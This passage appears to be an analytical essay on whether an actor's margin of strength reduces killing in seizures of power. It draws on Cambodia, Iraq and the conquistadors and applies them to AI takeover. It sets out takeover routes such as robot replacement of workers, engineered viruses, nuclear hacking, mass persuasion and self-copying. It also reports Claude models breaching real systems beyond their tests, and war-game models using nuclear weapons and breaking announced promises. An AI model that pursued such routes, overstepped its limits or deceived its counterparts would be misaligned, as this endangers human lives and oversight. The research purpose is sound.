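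Historians disagree about why the Khmer Rouge killed so many people. Ben Kiernan stresses the central leadership's control and its racial hatred of minorities, while Michael Vickery puts more weight on poor peasants' anger at people from the cities. Neither explanation depends on how narrowly the Khmer Rouge won.

There is some evidence for fear as well. Pol Pot, the Khmer Rouge leader, later said that the leadership had decided before its victory to empty the cities, because it didn't think it was strong enough to defend the new regime against enemy spies. He had an obvious reason to present the policy as self-defence. But the Khmer Rouge could have had a wide margin over the defeated army and still have doubted that it could control the population, because it was a small movement that had just taken control of two million suspicious city-dwellers.

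Cambodia contradicts the claim if margin means superiority over the other army, but less clearly if it means superiority over everyone who might reverse the victory. I think the case still counts against the claim under the second definition, because the Khmer Rouge kept killing for years after organised resistance inside the country had collapsed, and they did not need to starve people to be safe from them.

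Another seizure of power ended the mass killing. Vietnam's much stronger army invaded at the end of 1978 and took Phnom Penh in about two weeks. A guerrilla war continued for more than a decade, but the death rate was far lower than before.

### Iraq from 2003 and foreign-imposed regime change

The American-led coalition that invaded Iraq in March 2003 had fewer than 200,000 ground troops, and Iraq's army had perhaps twice as many. But the coalition controlled the air and had far better weapons, and Baghdad fell in three weeks.

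Both sides misjudged how the war would go. Saddam Hussein reportedly doubted that the Americans would go all the way to Baghdad and worried more about an uprising at home. In Washington, the deputy defence secretary dismissed the army chief's warning that the occupation could require several hundred thousand soldiers.

Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles reports of individual deaths, recorded about 7,000 civilian deaths during the invasion. Its total since 2003 is close to 200,000. Amy Hagopian and colleagues (2013) used a household survey to estimate about 405,000 excess deaths by 2011, with an uncertainty range of 48,000 to 751,000. Insurgents and sectarian militias did much of the killing.

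The political scientist Alexander Downes has studied whether Iraq was unusual. In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), he examines about 120 cases over the last two centuries in which a foreign power removed another country's ruler. He finds that foreign-imposed regime change makes civil war more likely and that the new rulers are more likely to lose power violently.

Downes gives two main reasons:

- **The defeated army can disintegrate.** Its soldiers scatter with their weapons and may start an insurgency. In Iraq, the occupation authority formally dissolved the army in May 2003, which left hundreds of thousands of trained men without jobs.
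- **The new ruler has to please two masters.** Policies that satisfy the foreign sponsor can anger people at home, who may then rebel. Policies that satisfy people at home can lead the sponsor to turn against the ruler.

Downes finds that after a foreign power wins, restoring a previous government is less destabilising than installing a new leader.

A wide margin may cause the defeated army to disintegrate, which is an important challenge to the claim. An army that negotiates a surrender still has commanders who can keep soldiers in their barracks, but one that collapses in three weeks may have nobody left who can agree to stop fighting. The ruler the foreign power installs may also have very little capability of his own, in which case the wide margin disappears when the foreign troops leave.

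However, countries that attract foreign intervention may already be unstable, which would make regime change look more harmful than it is. Intervention also doesn't always lead to civil war. None followed when the United States overthrew Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, in a few weeks in 1989 and 1990, though several hundred people died.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men and took Cuzco a year later, but Inca resistance continued in the mountains until 1572.

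In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses the conquests by Cortés and Pizarro to challenge a simple argument about AI. It holds that because an AI system would start with very few resources, it could take over only with godlike technology that made it stronger than the rest of the world combined. Neither man had godlike technology or was stronger than the empire he conquered. Kokotajlo's third example is a Portuguese commander who seized ports around the Indian Ocean in about six years.

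Kokotajlo sees military takeover as a process of persuading people to obey. A conqueror has to defeat some rivals in battle, but he doesn't have to fight them all at once. He also has to become the leader whom people expect others to rally around. Each victory brings allies who can help win the next one.

According to Kokotajlo, native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. At that share, an army with 900 Spaniards would have had 45,000 soldiers in total. Many of the allies were old enemies of the Aztecs and had their own reasons for wanting to destroy the empire.

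The Spaniards' technology helped, but not overwhelmingly. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, and many of the soldiers swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo says the Spaniards were nearly annihilated several times. Cortés was therefore a barely capable actor for much of the war, even with his allies.

One main objection to using these conquests as precedents is that they may have been selected because they succeeded. When an audience member asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen expeditions found little and died of starvation or something similar. He also pointed out that the Americas had no other empires as large as these two, so the failed expeditions may not have been failed conquests.

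The other objection is that disease weakened the empires. Smallpox struck the Aztecs in the middle of the war, and an epidemic may have helped to start the civil war that divided the Incas just before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo describes the empires as about 10,000 times larger than the forces that defeated them. If disease destroyed 90% of an empire's strength, its advantage would still be 1,000 to one. But an epidemic that kills rulers and breaks the chain of command could reduce an empire's strength by much more than it reduces the population.

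The Spaniards' tactics fit the claim fairly well. They were too few to control a hostile population, so they relied on hostages and terror. Atahualpa doesn't seem to have seen such a small group as a serious threat, and he came to meet Pizarro with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards killed thousands of them in a few hours and took him prisoner. In Mexico, estimates of deaths in the siege of the Aztec capital start at around 100,000.

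Cortés's dependence on allies may have added to the death toll. He wrote that they massacred people in the city and that he couldn't stop them. He may have been trying to shift the blame, but a leader whose own men made up one in fifty of the soldiers plausibly couldn't control the rest.

Besides fear, pleasure is a possible explanation for the cruelty. In 1542, the priest Bartolomé de las Casas, who had witnessed the Spanish conquests in the Caribbean, described massacres by both Cortés and Pizarro. According to Winter's *Conquest*, Las Casas thought the conquistadors took pleasure in the slaughter.

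Most of the deaths came in the century after the conquests, when the native populations of Mexico and Peru fell by millions, mainly because of disease, although forced labour and displacement probably made it worse. A larger Spanish army would have carried the same germs, so margin can explain very few of these deaths.

### How the cases compare

The table lists the cases roughly from the widest margin to the narrowest. The death tolls are approximate and don't all count the same thing.

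| Case | Margin of the seizer | Deaths during the seizure | Deaths afterwards | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | Overwhelming against the army, much narrower against insurgents | 7,000 civilians, plus soldiers | Close to 200,000 recorded civilian deaths | Yes for the seizure, no for what followed |
| Portugal, 1974 | Wide, because few people would defend the government | About six | Few in Portugal, many in former colonies | Yes |
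| Soviet Union, 1991 | Wide in force, but not in expectations | Three | No mass reprisals | Doesn't test it, because the coup failed |
| Cambodia, 1975 | Narrow for years, then decisive | About 250,000 in the civil war | 1.5–2 million | Yes for the war, no for what followed |
| Cortés and Pizarro | Narrow, and dependent on allies | At least 100,000 in Mexico alone | Millions, mostly from disease | Yes for the seizure, unclear afterwards |
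| Sudan, from 2023 | Close to parity | 150,000–400,000 so far | Nobody has won yet | Partly, because parity prolonged the war |
| Indonesia, 1965 | Very weak (Untung) | About a dozen | About 500,000, killed by the other side | No, if Suharto is the seizer |

Deaths during the seizure follow the pattern the claim predicts. They were low in Portugal, where the margin was wide, and in Indonesia, where the plotters were too weak to last two days. They were highest in Sudan, Cambodia and Mexico, where the two sides could fight for years. Losses in Lanchester's model follow the same pattern.

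Iraq is a partial exception, since thousands of civilians died despite the overwhelming margin. Many of Iraq's soldiers fought, whereas most of Portugal's did not. The two cases suggest that willingness to resist matters at least as much as the balance of weapons.

Deaths after the seizure don't follow the same pattern. Decisive victories preceded both the peaceful consolidation in Portugal and the mass killing in Cambodia. The Portuguese officers mostly wanted to end a war, while the Khmer Rouge wanted to remake society by force. I think this difference in aims explains the difference in deaths far better than any difference in margin.

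The later deaths also make up most of the totals. In Iraq, recorded civilian deaths after the invasion were more than 25 times those during it. In Cambodia, at least six times as many people died under the Khmer Rouge as in the civil war. A study limited to the fighting would support the claim in both countries but miss most of the harm.

The average death toll after decisive victories can depend heavily on a single choice of case. It is about 630,000 if we count no deaths after the coup in Portugal, 200,000 in Iraq and 1.7 million in Cambodia. If we replace Cambodia with Panama, where few people died after the invasion, the average falls to about 67,000.

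## Whether findings about human groups apply to AI systems

Nearly all the evidence on bloodshed in seizures of power comes from conflicts between people. It applies to AI systems only if the factors that drive or limit killing by humans work the same way for AI. The most important factors are how much the actor depends on living people, its means of killing, its estimate of its chances of success, and what it is unwilling to do.

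### Dependence on living people

A human ruler needs people to grow food, run power stations and serve in the army, and even the Khmer Rouge needed people to grow rice.

An AI system without robots also needs people to repair its power supply and replace its chips. But it might stop needing people altogether, which no human ruler has ever done.

Wood found that more capable rebels kill fewer civilians only if they rely on local support. An AI system with enough robots would be an extreme case of an actor that doesn't rely on that support.

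The earlier formula for killing, *k*(1 − *k* + *b*), where *k* is capability, shows how this could reverse the claim. We can write *b* as *r* − *d*, where *r* is other reasons to kill and *d* is dependence on people, so killing is *k*(1 − *k* + *r* − *d*). Suppose *r* is 0.5 and *d* starts at 0.5 for both a human ruler and an AI system. The ruler's *d* stays at 0.5, while the AI system's falls to 0.25 and then to 0 as it builds robots.

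| Actor | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.75 | *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ruler, who always needs people | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 |
| AI system that replaces people as it grows stronger | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

The human ruler stops killing as he becomes stronger, which fits the claim. The AI system starts at the same level of killing, but that level doubles as it becomes stronger.

The reversal occurs only if there is some other reason to kill. If *r* is 0, neither actor kills anybody at any of these levels. Losing a reason to spare people doesn't give an AI system a reason to kill them, though on Greenblatt's account industrial expansion could give it one.

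Dependence may also protect fewer people than it seems. An AI system that needed 50 million workers would depend on less than 1% of humanity, plus the farmers, doctors and others who keep those workers alive.

### How soon robots could replace workers

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots companies shipped in the first half of 2026. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports an industry body's count of more than 40,000 from China alone, supposedly 97% of the world total. But *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a total of just over 22,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists another count of 19,100 and says 22,000 is nearly four times the number shipped in the first half of 2025.

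*The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025 but only a few thousand were doing useful work. Customers had bought most of the others for entertainment. The American manufacturer Agility sold no robots in the first half of 2026, although it has an order for 1,000 that it will start to ship in 2027.

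If shipments are now 44,000 a year and quadruple every year, they will take about eight years to reach 3.5 billion a year, roughly the size of the world's workforce. Starting from 80,000 would shorten that by only about five months, so the growth rate matters much more than the disagreement over the count. Growth could slow as the industry gets larger, or speed up if AI systems take over the design of robots and factories.

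An AI system might need far fewer than 3.5 billion robots. At the same rate of growth, humanoid shipments would reach ten million a year in about four years. Counts of humanoids also exclude the millions of robot arms already working in factories. The system might need only one working site to start from, since solar panels can run for years with little maintenance while the system designs better machines. Or it could keep a few human helpers and kill people it had no use for.

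An AI system that attacked today would depend heavily on people, but one that attacked in ten years might not. Findings about rebels who need their neighbours are therefore a better guide to an attack today than to one in ten years.

### The ability to kill before the ability to control

Anyone who can kill millions of people usually commands a state already, so human plotters who are still too weak to take power can rarely kill on that scale. A captain with a column of tanks, for example, might kill hundreds.

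An AI system might be in that position. Releasing an engineered virus could be much easier than controlling billions of people, which would require persuading, watching or guarding them almost everywhere. Some AI researchers guess that such a virus could kill more than 90% of people, but that killing over 99% would probably be impossible until robots work well. Sceptics answer that the system would have little to gain, because the survivors could switch it off and it would have killed many of the people who maintain its hardware.

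Whether the gap is dangerous depends on what else the system can do by then. The table compares three orders in which an AI system could gain the ability to kill most people, to survive without them, and to take control without much killing. It assumes the system attacks as soon as it can win and survive.

| Order of abilities | Likely harm when the system first attacks |
|---|---|
| Kill, survive alone, control cleanly | Very high, because it can't yet win cleanly and doesn't need people |
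| Kill, control cleanly, survive alone | Low at first, because it needs people and can win without killing them |
| Control cleanly, kill, survive alone | Low at first, for the same reasons |

The claim is true for the first order, because a system that waited until it could control people cleanly would win with less bloodshed. In the other two orders, the first takeover that can succeed is fairly gentle, and most of the danger comes later, when the system no longer needs the people it rules. The order in which a system gains its abilities could therefore matter more than the level of any one of them.

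Nuclear weapons are the clearest present example of destructive power that an AI system might use without building it. One reader suggested to Greenblatt that a system could start a nuclear war by hacking software or impersonating human commanders. The reader worried most about a world with several AI systems, because each might accept a risky plan if another could strike first. But the reader was unsure how well robots and electronics would survive the explosions.

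Greenblatt replied that the explosions would probably kill fewer than a billion people directly, and that he knew of no strong argument that a nuclear winter would kill far more. Even if he is right, an AI system could kill hundreds of millions of people this way without getting any closer to governing the survivors.

### Human coups as a reference class

In the same exchange, Greenblatt said the record of human coups had moderately persuaded him to expect fewer deaths from an AI takeover, because coups typically kill a much smaller share of a country's people.

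Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover itself would kill 25% of people, fifty times the share killed in the massacres that followed Indonesia's failed coup in 1965. Those massacres killed about 500,000 of roughly 100 million people, or 0.5%, which would be about 40 million people in today's world population. Of the human cases, only Cambodia comes close to Greenblatt's estimate, and most of its deaths followed a civil war, not a coup. His figure is an average that includes a small chance of extinction, so he could still think that a typical takeover would kill far fewer.

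Coups kill few people partly because plotters take over institutions that keep running. The new president wants to keep the ministries, soldiers and taxpayers that the old one had. An AI system that already ran much of a government or a large company might take power similarly, through the position it held. One that attacked from outside and planned to replace human institutions with its own would be more like a foreign conqueror, so coups would be a poor guide to how many people it would kill.

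Freitas-Groff's reference classes are the arrival of much more intelligent species, known threats of human extinction, governments and corporations, earlier inventions, existing AI systems, and defective products, but not coups. Most of these classes describe how likely a catastrophe is or how much an actor ends up controlling, so they provide little information about how the actor treats people during a struggle.

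The comparison with intelligent species is the most relevant when the gap in capability is very wide. Depending on which animals and measures Freitas-Groff includes, the share of species that go extinct because of a newly intelligent one ranges from 0 to 67%, with a weighted average of about 7%. Most of the species that humans wiped out were no threat to them, but humans hunted them or took their land. Cattle and chickens, which humans need, have become extremely numerous, although many live in terrible conditions.

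This is roughly what we would expect if dependence matters more than margin. But Freitas-Groff cautions that the causes of biological extinction may differ from anything an AI system would do. Animals also couldn't negotiate with humans, and humans didn't learn to value other species by training on what those species had written.

A common objection to this method is that it turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps offering the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that seeing which comparisons a high or low estimate relies on is still useful. People who expect a nearly bloodless AI takeover are probably thinking of coups, while those who expect human extinction are probably thinking of what happened to the mammoths.

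### Judging the chance of success

An actor can wait for a wide margin only if it can judge that margin accurately. In Sudan, both generals expected to win quickly, and the war has lasted more than three years. Suppose an AI system attacks once it thinks its chance of success has reached 50%, but its estimates are always 20 percentage points too high. It will attack when its real chance is 30%, so it will usually fail, and any win will be narrow.

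The most detailed evidence on how AI systems misread real situations is an assessment published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. None of them was an attempt to seize power. The models were trying to finish their assigned exercises, and Anthropic found no wider goals, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done.

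In each test, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a real company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

Anthropic later showed the evidence the model had seen, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly identified only 1% as real during the original run. The model could recognise signs that a system was real, but it seems to have interpreted them differently once it had a plan under way.

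When Anthropic reran parts of the test with stronger signs that the surroundings were real, the model mentioned that they might be real more often but was about as likely to continue. Telling it unambiguously that the system was live stopped it from continuing by the same route. A reminder about the limits of the task stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next step, but only 40% when given three steps earlier.

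An AI system that behaved like this during a takeover might continue after the attempt began to fail. This would prolong the fighting, as happens when human commanders refuse to admit they are losing. But the Claude models misjudged where they were, not whether they could win a fight, so the incidents are only indirect evidence about overconfidence.

They also suggest that an AI system could cause collateral damage in a way that has no close human equivalent, by mistaking the real world for a simulation. A human plotter knows that bystanders exist, even if he doesn't care about them. A system that makes this mistake has no reason to take its victims into account, whatever its margin of capability.

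Capability doesn't explain the differences between the models very well. An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, though it usually continued when Anthropic reran the test from nearby points. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about the lower figure because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the test was simulated.

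Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that did not involve a mistake about internet access. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the internet, and it took a series of unauthorised actions there. The UK AI Security Institute reported the case in August.

### Restraint in war games

Researchers have looked for something like the inhibition in Carlsmith's framework by asking language models to play national leaders in a crisis.

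In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play simulated countries for 14 days. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were more common than escalation.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of this game with a small model. Asking it to think about de-escalation before each move cut its average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear use. The request added fewer than 50 words to about 1,800 words of instructions, so how restrained a model appears can depend heavily on small details of the set-up.

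In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

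At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, always when facing a deadline and either near-certain defeat or a threat to their survival. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two cases happened because the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most under time pressure. It used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline, but every time in games with one. This fits the threshold for striking, since an actor about to lose everything gains little by waiting. However, the deadlines came with different stories, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

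Payne's results also support the distinction between force and expectations. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had more nuclear power than its opponents, but it lost every game against other models because they didn't expect it to use its weapons.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of margin directly. Nine models advised a country that was competing for a resource and could destroy its opponent without risk of retaliation. Touchent varied only how well the country was doing before the last move. The country held 10% of the resource to its opponent's 55% when it was losing, each held 30% when they were tied, and the country held 55% to its opponent's 10% when it was winning. Each model decided 30 times in each situation, and the table shows how often it launched a nuclear attack when the instructions were in English.

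| Model | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all nine | 88% | 77% | 64% |

On average, the models launched less often as their country's position improved, which is what the claim predicts. But the effect comes from about half of them. Four models attacked nearly every time, even though their country was going to win anyway.

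The effect of margin was also sensitive to the language the model reasoned in. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet to reason entirely in English, its launch rate in the winning position rose from 40% to 93%, about the same as its rate in the level position. When it reasoned in Japanese, with the instructions still in English, the rate was 37%.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much more restraint. They tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, although the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

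Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and a strategic nuclear strike was possible. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 4 to 8 percentage points more often, and the other five didn't change significantly. If danger to the actor makes models more violent, the effect here was small. When Jensen and colleagues asked the models the same question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time.

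Part of the gap between 2% and Payne's 95% arises because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would still include it. A low rate per decision therefore isn't very reassuring in a long conflict, which is another reason to worry about narrow margins that prolong the fighting.

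Most of the remaining variation must come from the design of the games, because the same model behaved differently in each. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every English run of Touchent's experiment, in under 2% of answers in Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, and at very different rates in Payne's experiment, depending on the deadline.

Better reasoning doesn't seem to guarantee more restraint in AI models. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) reports that Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations in which models could take catastrophic actions, and found that stronger reasoning often increased the risk. However, this work compared the models' reasoning ability rather than how far they outmatched an opponent.

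### What role-play cannot show

Nobody dies in these games, and the models lose nothing if they fail. A model that plays a Cold War leader may be reproducing what people have written about such leaders rather than showing what it would do to gain power for itself. Touchent's instructions said that the model's leadership expected it to win, described the task as an academic simulation and did not mention civilians. Touchent used a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike.

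The games also measure which weapons the models choose, not how many bystanders die. GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets in one of Payne's games, while Gemini threatened cities in another. Both would count as nuclear escalation, but the death tolls could be very different. Without human players in the same scenarios, we can't tell whether the models were more violent than people would have been.

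The results from games are still relevant because the incidents at Anthropic show that a model can treat real systems as part of an exercise. If an AI system made that mistake during a conflict, its behaviour in games might be a better guide to its actions than its behaviour when it knows that people could get hurt.

### Copying, waiting, persuading and making deals

An AI takeover could cause less collateral damage than the human record suggests, partly because an AI system, unlike a human plotter, can copy itself. By one rough estimate, the computing power needed to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. With that much extra labour, a system might very quickly turn a narrow advantage over its opponents into a wide one. It might also have less reason to fear survivors, because they would have to find every copy to destroy it.

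But copies also reduce what an AI system loses by failing. In the first example of the threshold for striking, the system needed a 50% chance of success. If hidden copies meant that it lost nothing by failing, it would strike with a 40% chance. Copying could therefore lead to more attempts by systems with narrow margins, even if each system had less reason to kill.

An AI system doesn't grow old, so it could wait much longer to seize power than a colonel who is about to retire. Most rebels don't attack until they see a good opportunity, and an AI system could do useful work for people while it waited and they gave it more responsibility. It would lose this patience if its developers planned to replace it or if a rival AI system was about to act.

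Persuasion might make the greatest difference, if Singh is right that expectations decide coups. A general can phone a few dozen commanders, but an AI system could talk to every soldier in an army at once and give each of them a different reason to stand aside. It could lead most soldiers to expect it to win while it controlled hardly any weapons. But if people discovered what it was doing, they might fear for their lives and fight much harder than they would against a human plotter.

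An AI system could also offer people a deal, such as good treatment in return for their help. This would suit a system that still needed workers, and it could take fewer resources than fighting. But nothing in Payne's games suggests that current models are inclined to compromise. The models made about 650 choices in total and never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when they were losing.

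Their promises weren't very reliable either. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced roughly three quarters of the time, and Gemini only half the time. Claude mostly did what it had announced when little was at stake, but beyond the lowest levels of escalation it usually acted more aggressively than it had said it would. People who had seen a system behave like that would have good reason to refuse its offer and keep fighting.
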